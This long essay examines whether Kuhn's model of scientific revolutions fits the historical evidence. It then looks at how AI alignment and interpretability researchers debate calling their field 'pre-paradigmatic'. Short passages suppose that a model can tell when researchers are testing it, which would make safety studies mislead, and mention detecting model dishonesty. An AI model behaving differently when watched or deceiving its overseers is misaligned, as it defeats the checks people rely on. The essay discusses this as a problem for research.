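The timing of an early death has little to do with the state of a theory, so the comparison gives better evidence of cause and effect than most historical cases. It indicates that a prominent person can keep outsiders away from a field, and that the field may take a new direction once that person is gone, without any build-up of anomalies. Kuhn's model barely covers this kind of change. The result does fit his view that communities convert gradually as people are replaced. However, nobody in the study had to abandon a paradigm. An outsider may bring a new technique to a field, or study a new disease there, while accepting all of its basic theory, and citation counts don't distinguish this from a small revolution.

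None of these measures tracks exemplars. To track them, researchers would need to compare the problems that students in different laboratories work through and see whether those students solve new problems in the same way.

### Kindi's defence

The philosopher Vasso Kindi has defended Kuhn most thoroughly against tests of this kind. In *The Kuhnian Straw Man*, she argues that Kuhn never offered an empirical generalization, so historical counterexamples can't refute him.

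She argues in part that critics attack claims Kuhn did not make, such as the stereotype that revolutions are rare, sudden and irrational. Kuhn allowed for frequent small revolutions, and he used the word "conversion" for a process that can take a generation. He also left room for persuasion by argument, although people who start from different paradigms may have to argue about their premises first.

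She also thinks that Kuhn's central arguments were philosophical, and sets out the main one in *The Role of Evidence in Judging Kuhn's Model* (2015). Scientists can recognise an anomaly only if their paradigm has taught them what to expect. If a later paradigm leads scientists to expect the same result, the two paradigms must give different predictions about it, so neither can follow logically from the other. Scientists who want a single account of those phenomena therefore have to replace the old paradigm. They could avoid the conflict by restricting every theory to phenomena already observed, but then nobody could use a theory to explore anything new, and research would stop. Kuhn concluded that a growing science must have revolutions, whatever the historical record contains.

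In 1965 the philosopher N. R. Hanson asked whether Kuhn was making a historical claim, which might be false, or giving a set of definitions that no evidence could refute. Kindi proposes avoiding this choice by treating the model as what Ludwig Wittgenstein called an object of comparison, something we hold up against the facts to make certain features stand out. We can measure things with a yardstick without claiming that everything is a yard long. In the same way, she thinks, we can use Kuhn's model to notice how scientists learn from examples and how their traditions differ, without claiming that every science goes through the same stages.

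She reads Kuhn as challenging an ideal image in which all science follows one method and steadily accumulates truths. The logical positivists whom people associate with that image did not mean their account of theories to describe scientists' work either. Carl Hempel, for example, called it a schematic explication of certain logical features. So it would be odd to read Kuhn as simply replacing their inaccurate description with an accurate one.

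Some of Kuhn's own behaviour fits this reading. When people asked him whether a development was normal or revolutionary, he usually said he didn't know, because answering would take close historical research. After he published a long history of Planck's work on heat radiation in 1978, someone at a lecture asked whether he had found incommensurability in it, and he realised he had not thought about it. Reviewers also noticed the absence of his famous vocabulary. Staley reports in *Reading Black-Body Theory* that the journal *Isis* titled its symposium on the book "Paradigm Lost?". The historian Anke te Heesen argues that Kuhn interviewed quantum physicists to test his model, but Potters finds little evidence for this and thinks he mainly wanted to collect as many historical sources as possible.

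### What the philosophical argument leaves out

Moti Mizrahi is not satisfied with such defences. In the paper that started his exchange with Kindi and others, he looked for an argument for incommensurability and found neither a valid deductive argument nor good inductive support. According to Kindi, Mizrahi pointed out that a new theory might add to an old one instead of replacing it, so in principle both phlogiston and oxygen could exist. He also offered a case from the study of anastomoses, the connections between blood vessels, in which he thinks later researchers kept and extended earlier ideas.

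Kindi replies that Kuhn considered whether new theories only add to old ones, and gave reasons for rejecting that view. She also notes that another participant, James Marcum, read the same episode about blood vessels in a way that favours Kuhn. She takes this as a sign that historical evidence can fit different philosophical accounts. Kuhn himself said that anyone who wants to confirm a theory "can go and do history so it confirms it".

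That remark is a good reason to choose cases carefully, but it doesn't justify giving up on evidence. Gingerich's recalculation of the planetary tables could have shown that astronomers were adding more and more epicycles before Copernicus. It showed that they weren't, and no reinterpretation will change that finding.

Kindi's reading also fits poorly with what Kuhn believed when he wrote the book. He later recalled that he and most of his colleagues had thought of history as a source of empirical evidence, and that they had overemphasised the empirical side of their work. In 1962 he called the steady accumulation of unexpected discoveries "an almost non-existent exception to the rule of scientific development". This sounds like a claim about frequency, as does his later concession that crises are only the usual prelude to revolutions, since a definition would not need the word "usual". Kindi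 may have found the best use for the model, but it is probably not the one Kuhn first intended.

The philosophical argument holds if a new theory is what removes the anomaly, but often something else does. Clairaut removed the discrepancy in the moon's motion by correcting the mathematics, without changing Newton's theory. Even when a new theory does remove the anomaly, the argument shows only that it must disagree with its predecessor somewhere. It doesn't follow that the disagreement is large, that methods and standards change with the theory, or that a crisis comes first. Newton's theory contradicted Kepler's laws but kept them as close approximations, and astronomers could accept it without first losing confidence in Kepler. Those three further claims are the ones historians have tested, and logic alone can't support them.

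Still, Kindi's version of the model achieves what she thinks Kuhn wanted. To refute the idea that science always accumulates, he needed only a few genuine exceptions, even if they were atypical. For example, physicists lost a correct result about gases in electric fields for several years when they adopted the old quantum theory, and Lavoisier's followers largely neglected a real pattern that the phlogistonists had noticed. These cases count against the idealised image no matter how many sciences fail to fit Kuhn's cycle.

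### Where the model came from

Galison, drawing on Kuhn's biography, agrees that Kuhn did not arrive at his model by surveying many revolutions. Most of its elements were already in public lectures that Kuhn gave in Boston in 1951, eleven years before the book. In them he called the shared framework an "orientation", which accumulates ad hoc assumptions until the field reaches a crisis and a revolution replaces it.

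Much of this came from psychology. Kuhn was reading Jean Piaget, who studied how children's concepts develop, and he drew parallels between scientists and the children in Piaget's studies. He used the word "crisis" both for a child caught between two meanings of "as far as" and for the confusion of people in an experiment who glimpsed a playing card with the wrong colour, such as a red spade. By 1962 he had removed nearly all mention of Piaget and relied on more recent experiments on perception.

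Kuhn also set his audience a puzzle. Take a square grid of two alternating types of square, and remove the top right and bottom left corners. Can you cover the rest with pieces that each cover two adjacent squares? At the next lecture he described the grid as a checkerboard and the pieces as dominoes. The missing corners have the same colour, so the board has thirty squares of one colour and thirty-two of the other. Each domino covers one of each, so two squares of the same colour must be left over and the board can't be covered. Kuhn called the puzzle a "paradigm" of what a new orientation can do. It illustrates well how a familiar example makes a problem solvable, but it involves one person and a single moment of insight, whereas a scientific community has hundreds of people with different equipment and different reasons for changing their minds.

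Galison thinks Kuhn's work as a physicist also shaped his picture of science. Almost all of that work was what Kuhn would later call normal science. During the war he belonged to a small group at Harvard that developed ways to jam German radar. He estimated, for example, how strong an echo a ship would return, using rough formulas that he knew could be off by a factor of ten. At the large radar laboratory nearby, big teams of scientists and engineers were inventing new physics, but Kuhn's group was under orders not to communicate with them. His doctoral research was also mostly individual work with established theory, and the great revolution in his subject had happened two decades earlier on another continent.

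Paul Feyerabend sensed something similar when he read the draft in 1961, and he accused Kuhn of hiding a preference for science under a single paradigm. "You insinuate that this is what historical research teaches you," he wrote. If Kindi is right, Kuhn could admit to using an ideal type but deny that he had disguised it as history. Feyerabend complained that readers could not tell the difference, and the way the word "paradigm" was later used suggests he had a point.

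Galison's account gives us a reason to ask how far Kuhn's model extends, though Kuhn could still have learned something true about all science from the physics he knew. Galison suggests reading the model as an analysis of the physics of the 1930s, which Kuhn made in the 1940s and applied to the science of the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries. He doubts that it can help much with a particle experiment that has 2,500 collaborators, or with research that is partly a start-up company. Schweber (2016), in *On Kuhnian and Hacking-Type Revolutions*, likewise argues that the practice and institutions of science have changed since the mid-1970s in ways that conflict with Kuhn's assumptions.

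### Using the model to predict

Lorraine Daston reports a more radical conclusion in *History of Science without Structure* (2016): most of her fellow historians no longer believe that any general structure could do justice to their subject. She also describes how scientists learn a paradigm as a gradual process that "proceeds in fits and starts", rather than a sudden conversion (quoted in Kindi).

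Daston is describing what historians now look for, and a profession can lose interest in a question without answering it. Philosophers haven't settled it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* says it is controversial whether there have been any revolutions in Kuhn's strict sense, and even what one would be. Shan, in *The Historiography of Scientific Revolutions*, finds no consensus on the best unit for analysing them. Some people still hope for general laws, and eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *The Laws of Scientific Change* introduces students to the question of whether one universal mechanism governs how theories and methods change. But historians don't currently agree on a pattern that could be used to forecast a field's future.

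Kindi's defence doesn't help anyone who wants to make predictions with Kuhn's model. We can use an object of comparison to decide what to look at in a field, such as which solved problems its students copy, but not to predict that competing schools will soon give way to a single paradigm or that a field full of anomalies is close to a revolution. Anyone who makes these predictions is treating the model as a generalization about how sciences develop, so the counterexamples count fully against it. They can't consistently respond to a failed prediction by saying that the model was only a way of looking at things.

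A forecaster also needs to know how often crises lead to revolutions, which studies of famous revolutions don't show. Suppose we followed many fields for a long time and found 20 revolutions, 18 of which came after a crisis. That would strongly support Kuhn's claim that crises usually come first. But suppose we also found 180 crises that ended when someone solved the problem by ordinary methods or the field put it aside, which Kuhn agreed can happen. Then only 18 of the 198 crises, or about 9 per cent, led to a revolution. These figures are invented, and the true share might be much higher or lower. A historian who studies only revolutions can't estimate it, because the crises that ended without one are missing from the sample.

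The same gap affects predictions about young fields. Historians know a good deal about the study of electricity, which moved from rival schools to a shared framework, and much less about subjects that stayed divided, split up or disappeared. Until someone counts those as well, we can infer very little about a divided field's chances from the fact that several successful sciences once had competing schools.

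## What alignment researchers mean by "pre-paradigmatic"

AI alignment is a young and divided field, and its researchers often use Kuhn's vocabulary to decide what to do next. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the field's aim in the common way, as ensuring that AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Much of the work concerns existing systems. Researchers train language models on people's ratings of their answers, test how the models behave in unusual situations, and try to find out what happens inside them. Others work on theory, including agent foundations, the study of what it means for a system to be an agent with goals. Many people in the field worry most about future systems more capable than humans, which they can't yet test.

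Researchers have called alignment pre-paradigmatic since at least 2021, mostly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that host much of the field's informal discussion. In one discussion there, a member of the team that runs LessWrong said that most people who use the word don't seem to have read Kuhn, and admitted not knowing what they meant by it.

### Concepts, problems and standards

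Some researchers use "pre-paradigmatic" to mean that the field lacks the right concepts. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a 2021 guide for newcomers, the independent researcher John Wentworth wrote that the field had neither the answers nor the right "frames", meaning ways of picking out the key problems and the tools for them. He explained his "fundamental confusion" about agency similarly in *The Plan*, from the same year, where the first unknown he listed was which questions were most important to ask. He was writing a year before ChatGPT, and described alignment as largely a future problem with a technology that nobody had invented yet.

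Others have meant that researchers don't agree on what the problem is. By 2023, an introduction to the field had borrowed the American Psychological Association's definition of a pre-paradigmatic science as one with no consensus about the nature of its subject or how to approach it. The introduction explained that this meant there was no generally accepted description of the alignment problem. Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations, uses the word for a field without generally accepted concepts, theories or methods. But its short definition, *Pre-paradigmatic*, which was online in 2025, adds that researchers do broadly agree on a cluster of problems for which they want a paradigm.

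The word can also mean that researchers have no shared way of recognising good work. Adam Shimi, who studies the methods of alignment research, compared the field with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time or memory a problem requires. A trained reader of a complexity theory paper can usually tell what type of result it contains, such as a proof that no algorithm can beat a certain speed, and knows how results of that type fit together. Shimi found that the author's name was often the best clue to where a new alignment post fit in the field.

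Researchers can accept the same result and still disagree about whether alignment advanced. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. If the aim is to make models do what their users want, this looks like progress in alignment. But *What just happened?*, a critical history written in 2026 by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that someone who only wanted more powerful AI would have done nearly the same work.

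*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) applies Kuhn's term to the neighbouring field of AI forecasting, because forecasters lack shared standards for what counts as evidence, which questions to ask, and how to interpret observations. For instance, a system that outperforms people in 80 per cent of domains may be close to general intelligence or far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 per cent. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more confident about measurement. It reports its author's impression that more capable models have also become more aligned on several measures, including compliance with written specifications of their behaviour, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

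Other writers of 2026 use "paradigm" without implying that the field as a whole has one or lacks one. *What just happened?* describes a "partial paradigm shift" towards a more empirical approach, which began around the time of OpenAI's founding and was connected with Paul Christiano's idea of "prosaic AGI", human-level AI that people could build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the word for much smaller things, such as weak-to-strong generalisation. In this research paradigm, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. They then measure how much of the gap between the weak model's score and the score of a strong model trained on correct answers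 has been closed. If the weak model scores 60, and the strong model scores 80 when trained on correct answers and 75 when trained on the weak model's answers, it has recovered (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or three quarters, of the gap.

Other researchers can copy this set-up and try to raise the number, so it works much like one of Kuhn's exemplars. In his 1969 Postscript, Kuhn held that every scientific community has a paradigm of some kind. If so, alignment researchers already have paradigms, and "pre-paradigmatic" has to mean that none of them gives the whole field puzzles it can expect to solve.

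### Explaining frames or solving problems

Wentworth drew practical advice from the label. He quoted Kuhn on optics before Newton, when no author could take shared foundations for granted. He argued that alignment researchers likewise can't assume their readers share their frame, so they have to put a lot of effort into explaining their frames, tools, agenda and strategy. He thought this would help them get funding and useful criticism, and that it was a necessary step towards a paradigm for the field.

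Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thought this advice was misguided. He pointed out that, in Kuhn's account, a paradigm wins by doing better than its competitors on "a few problems that the group of practitioners has come to recognize as acute", not by researchers exchanging ideas until they settle on a weighted average of their frames. Kwa therefore recommended talking to other schools mainly to learn which problems they consider important, and then solving some of those problems with one's own frame. He suggested five researchers whose judgement could represent five parts of the field: Nate Soares, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and David Bau.

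Shimi agreed that solving hard problems matters, but had two reservations. The first was that Kuhn's concept of a paradigm oversimplifies history, because fields often have many pieces of paradigms at once, or a strong paradigm for the part they have solved and disputed alternatives for the rest. He thought discussions on LessWrong would improve if they relied less on one influential book from the 1960s.

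His other reservation was that Kwa had been unfair to Wentworth, who also wanted researchers to apply their frames to concrete problems. Explaining a frame is still useful, because readers with a different frame may not see that there is a problem. Somebody also has to promote a new paradigm. A later researcher may combine several clumsy frames into a better one, as Newton did with Kepler's laws and Galileo's work on motion, but only if people have stated those frames clearly.

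Kwa reads Kuhn more accurately than Wentworth does. In the passage Wentworth quoted, Kuhn describes long explanations as a burden on researchers who have no paradigm, and he does not present them as the way out of that situation. Franklin's success with the Leyden jar also fits Kwa's advice, because electricians of every school knew that the jar gave a violent shock and wanted to know why. Yet Dufay won agreement with a new distinction between two kinds of electricity, which his colleagues had to understand before they could see that it solved their problem. Explaining a frame and solving a shared problem are therefore harder to separate than they appear in the exchange.

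Shimi's historical point also holds up well. For example, the chemists who disagreed about the formula of water still shared much of their laboratory practice. Historians have moved toward a similar view. Kindi, in *Kuhn and the History of Science*, quotes Andrew Pickering's complaint about "the claustrophobic image of the unitary paradigm".

However, Kwa's advice requires rival groups to agree on which problems are important and what would count as a solution. People who doubted the Leyden jar could touch it and feel the shock. But if an alignment researcher shows that a method works on current models, a colleague who expects future systems to behave differently may not be convinced. The advice therefore suits the field that Dovetail describes, where researchers agree on the problems, better than one where they also lack shared standards for judging solutions.

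### Kwa's doubts about the comparison

Kwa later gave five reasons for thinking that people in AI safety overrate the Kuhnian view of their field. Two concern Kuhn himself. Kwa wrote that Kuhn's ideas are not universally accepted and have no clear empirical support beyond the cases in his book, and that terms such as "preparadigmatic" often cause misunderstanding. He said a study could change his mind if it defined "paradigm" and "normal science" precisely and tested Kuhn's ideas on data since the 1960s. Sociologists have measured agreement in whole fields, but nobody has done quite the study he asked for. Kindi would reply that Kuhn never advanced an empirical hypothesis. If she is right, people can't use the label to predict what will happen to alignment, which is close to Kwa's argument.

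Kwa's next reason was that AI safety aims to build an artefact, a superintelligence that is good for humanity. Physicists without a shared framework can disagree about what an explanation is or what progress means. Kwa thought people in AI safety agree much more about their goal and are confused about how to reach it. The wartime radar laboratory supports his view, since its physicists and engineers built working equipment without agreeing on how to describe a waveguide.

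But there may be less agreement about ends than there appears to be. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* observes that different stakeholders define the objectives of alignment in competing ways, and that researchers have done comparatively little theoretical work on how they do so. The builders of radar could also switch it on to see whether it worked. Wentworth made a related point in *The Plan* using the example of a very tall tower, whose builders would mostly test metals and loaded beams rather than towers. Builders who want the same tower can still disagree about which of those tests matter.

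Kwa also doubted that alignment would turn out like physics. Physicists can often find a concept, such as temperature, that lets them describe the world with simple laws. He expected AI agents to be complex and hard to predict, so that theories about them would look more like those in biology. Researchers might then understand the general picture early and communicate easily, but spend most of their time on the mechanisms they need to control. Shimi has made a similar argument. When physicists have to guess an unknown function, they usually try a dull one, such as a constant or an exponential, and are often right. The same guess would fail for much of what a neural network learns.

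Biology is a reasonable comparison for alignment research. Slate Star Codex quotes a reader who thinks the major advance in the study of science between about 1980 and 2000 was realising that molecular biology works too differently from fundamental physics for one theory to cover both. Biologists who study model organisms came to cooperate closely through standard specimens and shared databases, without an elegant law to unite them. The history of the thermometer supports Kwa less well, because temperature did not look simple while thermometers with different liquids gave different readings. We therefore can't infer from the present untidiness of alignment research whether someone will find a simple concept underneath it.

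Kwa's last reason was that until recently researchers had no artificial agents to study, so they could not begin to develop theories that make testable predictions. He thought the Kuhnian view applied better to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, than to alignment as a whole. His point about the lack of agents is now somewhat weaker. Bowkis and colleagues discuss agents that do parts of alignment research, so researchers now have agents to experiment on, although not the superhuman ones they worry about most.

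### Whether money and more people can help

Some people infer from the label that alignment can't yet make good use of money or of large numbers of researchers. In a 2023 version of this argument, the contrast is with projects such as Wikipedia, which thousands of people can work on in parallel. Alignment is harder to divide up, on this view, because researchers lack an agreed description of the problem. The proposed remedy was to split the problem into parts that established fields could take over. For example, computer scientists could work on a purely mathematical optimisation problem while others tried to express human values mathematically.

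Kuhn partly supports the inference. He thought researchers can do detailed work only once they stop arguing about foundations, and detailed work is the easiest to divide among many people. But he never claimed that effort before a paradigm is wasted, and the rival schools of electricians he described produced the Leyden jar. Wentworth drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same label. He thought the lack of a paradigm made alignment especially suitable for independent researchers with unusual backgrounds, and reported that the field's main grant-maker complained of having too few good projects to fund.

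The historical record doesn't support the strong version of the inference. Many laboratories could work on high-temperature superconductors at once, without much help from theory, because each could tell whether its sample was a superconductor.

That condition is harder to meet in alignment, and Bowkis and colleagues explain why without relying on Kuhn. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria for success. Alignment has many fuzzy tasks on which, they argue, human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then have to judge what the results imply. They also have to combine many results whose errors may be related.

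An invented example shows why related errors matter. Suppose five studies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly indicating that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five mislead is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose all five assume the model can't tell when researchers are testing it. This assumption has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and if it is false, every study misleads. The chance that all five mislead is then at least 5 per cent, 5,000 times the earlier figure. Adding more studies that rely on the same assumption can't bring the chance below 5 per cent.

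Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to get worse if AI agents do the research. Copies of one agent have the same training, so they may make the same mistakes, and training them on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. In most sciences, later researchers correct such errors, but in alignment they might do so only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

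A shared paradigm would not necessarily prevent this. One of the paper's examples of bad judgement is nineteenth-century physicists' belief in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Physics was a mature science by then, and this mistake was among the beliefs physicists shared. So more money and people can already help with the crisp parts of alignment research, but they will help much less with the fuzzy parts until someone finds better ways to check the work, whether or not the field has a paradigm.

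### How much of the work will last

Another inference is that later researchers will throw out most of the field's current work. A participant in one online discussion put the share at more than 80 per cent, and suggested that even this might be the best case for a pre-paradigmatic field. They concluded that outsiders have little reason to trust or engage with the work.

Kuhn thought that the profession stops reading the older schools once a paradigm wins. But he also wrote that the rival schools of optics had all contributed concepts, phenomena and techniques that Newton drew on. Similarly, electrical researchers gave up the theory of effluvia but kept Gray's discovery of conduction, the Leyden jar and Dufay's distinction. If alignment resembles these cases, its general theories are more likely to be discarded than its observations and techniques.

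The 80 per cent figure is a guess, and a high figure would not distinguish alignment from other sciences. According to Cole, most work at the research frontier of every science is soon forgotten. Scientists in mature fields also abandon widely accepted theories, as chemists did with Lavoisier's theory of acids.

The subject matter provides a better reason to expect heavy losses. Alignment researchers disagree about how much they can learn about much more capable systems from experiments on current ones. The most optimistic view is that a method that aligns today's systems will also align their successors. The most pessimistic is that its success today is no evidence that it will. If the pessimists are right, most current experiments will lose their value for the problem that worries people most, and so will any paradigm built on them, however many researchers have accepted it.

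The label also doesn't justify ignoring a field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls its own subject pre-paradigmatic but says the underlying questions, such as which jobs AI could automate, matter for decisions now.

### Whether to aim for one paradigm

Some writers go further and argue that researchers can't solve alignment until the field reaches normal science. Shimi said he had often heard people wish for a paradigm in private conversation, although a reader of his essay on the subject suspected they were only complaining about how confusing the field was. The LessWrong team member who wondered what others meant by the word had once wanted a paradigm too, but now preferred a field that could create paradigms, find their faults and replace them.

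The goal of establishing a paradigm doesn't follow from Kuhn's account. He thought research under a single paradigm is efficient, so it is understandable that alignment researchers want one. But in his history, a field gets its paradigm from an impressive achievement, and researchers can't bring about such an achievement by deciding to agree.

Shimi rejected two ways of unifying the field. Researchers could adopt a paradigm for some basic concept such as agency, as computer scientists use the Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer, to define what computers can do. But a field's first paradigm seldom answers the questions that researchers consider fundamental under later ones, and replacing it can take decades or longer. Alternatively, researchers could settle on shared assumptions about what future AI will be like and what good behaviour means, which would give them clear puzzles, but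 perhaps the wrong ones. Shimi preferred to let several paradigms coexist, with researchers stating which kind of AI and which idea of good behaviour they assume in each piece of work.

The chemists' dispute over the formula of water supports his view well, because much of the evidence that settled it came from a group whose main aim was classification. But the dispute lasted half a century, and many alignment researchers think they have far less time. Shimi saw this as a reason not to bet everything on one approach. It could equally be a reason to concentrate on the best approach, if researchers could agree on which that was.

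A field might instead try to agree on standards first. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes enforceable rules for alignment researchers, such as registering studies in advance and keeping claims in proportion to the evidence. It builds on a 2023 series of posts in which Nora Ammann asked what counts as evidence and progress in alignment but deliberately did not set formal norms.

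Regnault's work on thermometers shows that a shared standard can come before a shared theory. His standard was useful because instruments could fail it, as mercury thermometers did. Bacon's plan for natural histories achieved less, because the compilers who followed it still could not tell which of their facts would prove informative. Alignment researchers could likewise follow every rule about registration and proportion and still not know which tests of today's models will be informative about more capable ones.

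## Mechanistic interpretability as a test of the label

Thomas Kwa thought Kuhn's vocabulary suited interpretability better than alignment as a whole. Interpretability researchers have also argued about the word "pre-paradigmatic" in unusual detail, naming the concepts, methods and failures they have in mind.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Engineers can look up every number in a language model, but because they train the network instead of writing it by hand, they don't know what the numbers do. If researchers understood the numbers, they might be able to tell when a model is being dishonest. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

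### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

Each neuron in a network produces a number, its activation, for every input. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but many seemed to stand for several. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes an often-cited neuron in an image-recognition model that fired for fox faces and also for the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If most neurons are like this, a list of the active ones won't show which concepts the network is using.

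The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that networks represent more features than they have neurons. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents as a pattern across many neurons. Suppose a layer must represent three features with two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative. We can give the features directions 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, we multiply each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and add the results. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. If we ignore negative readings, we correctly detect only A. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are only about 0.5 each. The scheme therefore works well only if features rarely occur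 together. It also makes the first neuron polysemantic, because all three features change its activation.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts a model's activations, h, into a much longer list, f, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. In its simplest form, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where ĥ is the rebuilt version and λ sets the penalty on the entries of f. If this works, each entry corresponds to one feature. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a feature in Claude for the Golden Gate Bridge. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* recounts that when researchers artificially boosted it, Claude brought the bridge into its answers however irrelevant it was.

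### Tan's three criteria

Some researchers hope that this work will lead to a general theory of deep learning. Tan (2024), in *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*, argued that it can't produce one without paradigms, because researchers who lack the right concepts will misread good data. He borrowed a thought experiment from Lucius Bushnaq about a network that tracks the entropy of a physical system. Researchers who had never heard of entropy would find a feature that becomes more active when the system is warmer and also when two gases mix, and they would probably call it polysemantic.

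Tan wanted a paradigm to have good evidence, to apply to many cases, and to be open-ended enough for others to build on. He gave each of four candidates a score out of 5 on each criterion.

| Candidate | Main idea | Evidence | Generality | Open-endedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical framework for transformers | A language model's computation splits into many almost linear functions | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
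| Linear representation hypothesis | Networks represent features as directions | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Superposition hypothesis | Networks represent more features than they have neurons | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Singular learning theory | A mathematical theory of models whose parameters the data do not fully determine | 5 | 3 | 3 |

He asked readers to treat his scores for singular learning theory with great caution, since he knew little about it. The mathematical framework, which Anthropic published in 2021, scored highest, but he thought it described models at too low a level. He compared using it to answering biological questions with chemistry, which could describe an organism completely without revealing whether it has goals. The linear representation hypothesis has known exceptions, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. It also makes few predictions, because a researcher who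 fails to find a direction for some concept can't tell whether the hypothesis is wrong or the dataset is flawed.

Tan was more hopeful about superposition but pointed out that polysemantic neurons are an observation and superposition is only one explanation of them. Readable features from sparse autoencoders don't establish that this explanation is right, because an autoencoder may just be sorting inputs into clusters. If animals differed only in leg and tail length, for example, it might find one feature each for snakes, giraffes and dogs, and miss the two lengths.

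Tan asks more of a paradigm than Kuhn did. Kuhn thought a paradigm's early success is mostly a promise of success, so Tan's scores of 3 for evidence and 5 for open-endedness are roughly what we should expect of a young paradigm. Tan was using sparse autoencoders because he was confident that superposition was essentially correct, and working from an unproven but fruitful assumption is close to what Kuhn called normal science. He also scored only theories, leaving out the techniques and worked examples that researchers might share without agreeing on a theory.

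### Sharkey's two waves

In June 2025 Lee Sharkey, another interpretability researcher, argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the field has always had a paradigm. He argued that it inherited this paradigm from computational neuroscience, which studies how brains process information, and from connectionism, the tradition of explaining thought with networks of simple units.

The inherited concepts include the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can overlap. The methods are also similar. Interpretability researchers collect the inputs that most strongly activate an artificial neuron, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with living neurons in 1959, and they switch off parts of a network, just as neuroscientists cool or burn parts of a brain. The two fields also count the same kinds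 of findings as contributions, such as the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron that neuroscientists reported in 2005 and the "Donald Trump" neuron that interpretability researchers reported in 2021.

Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguished two smaller ones, which he called waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers mostly studied neurons in image-recognition networks. Some colleagues doubted that these networks had any interesting structure, so finding any counted as progress. Polysemantic neurons then caused a crisis, which Sharkey found odd because neuroscientists had known of similar neurons since perhaps 1998. The second wave began in 2022 with a detailed study of superposition in very small networks, and sparse autoencoders soon followed. Neuroscience had had a version of that method since 1996.

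Some of the problems with sparse autoencoders were ordinary puzzles. The penalty in the formula above makes the entries smaller than they should be, for example, and several groups worked on corrections. But Sharkey listed seven anomalies that nobody had fully resolved:

1. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
2. Some features take up several dimensions, and researchers have no general way to find them or tell where they stop.
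3. Features lie in geometric arrangements that the theory doesn't explain.
4. An autoencoder with too few entries misses features, while the features in a larger one turn out not to be basic units.
5. As an autoencoder grows, broad features split into narrow ones, and a specific feature can absorb cases on which a general one should also be active.
6. It is unclear what it means for a feature to extend across several layers or attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words). The partial solutions conflict with one another.
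7. Results are mixed when researchers use features for practical tasks.

Sharkey thought the field had entered a second crisis, finally triggered by a 2025 report by Smith and colleagues on practical uses. He added that a crisis doesn't require everyone to be unhappy and that good work was continuing. In March 2025, for instance, Anthropic had traced features in Claude as it completed a rhyming couplet and found that the model was preparing the word "rabbit" before it began the line.

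Sharkey proposed parameter decomposition, which his own team was developing, as a possible solution. It splits up a network's parameters, the numbers that stay fixed after training, whereas sparse autoencoders split up its activations, which change with every input. The pieces have to add up to the original network, each should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need only a few of them. If one piece stores the fact that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to remove that piece without affecting inputs that don't involve the fact. A feature would then be a property of the input that activates a particular piece, which would resolve the first anomaly. He stressed that this was not yet a third wave.

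### The replies

Adam Shai agreed with much of the essay but doubted that parameter decomposition was a new paradigm. He rewrote part of Sharkey's case for it as a case for "activation decomposition", an existing approach, to show that the argument depended little on the difference between the two. Sharkey replied that he had not called parameter decomposition a paradigm, and that a method designed to fix the anomalies of existing work will tend to resemble that work.

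Another reader said that people use "pre-paradigmatic" to mean that a field has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. Tan suggested saying that the field "lacks good paradigms". The reader still wanted a single word, because they thought such fields share features that affect how people should do research in them. If the word means that, Sharkey's history doesn't refute the label, because a field can inherit a complete paradigm that works badly. Sharkey himself thought computational neuroscience had not made a huge amount of progress.

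A reader with a background in neuroscience questioned whether interpretability inherited the ideas on Sharkey's list from that field. Many of them date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped, and almost every experimental science disables parts of a system to see what happens. The reader asked whether interpretability would look any different today if computational neuroscience had never existed. This is a good test, and the answer probably varies by method. Researchers would surely have tried removing parts of a network, but they might have been slower to adopt some ways of analysing activations.

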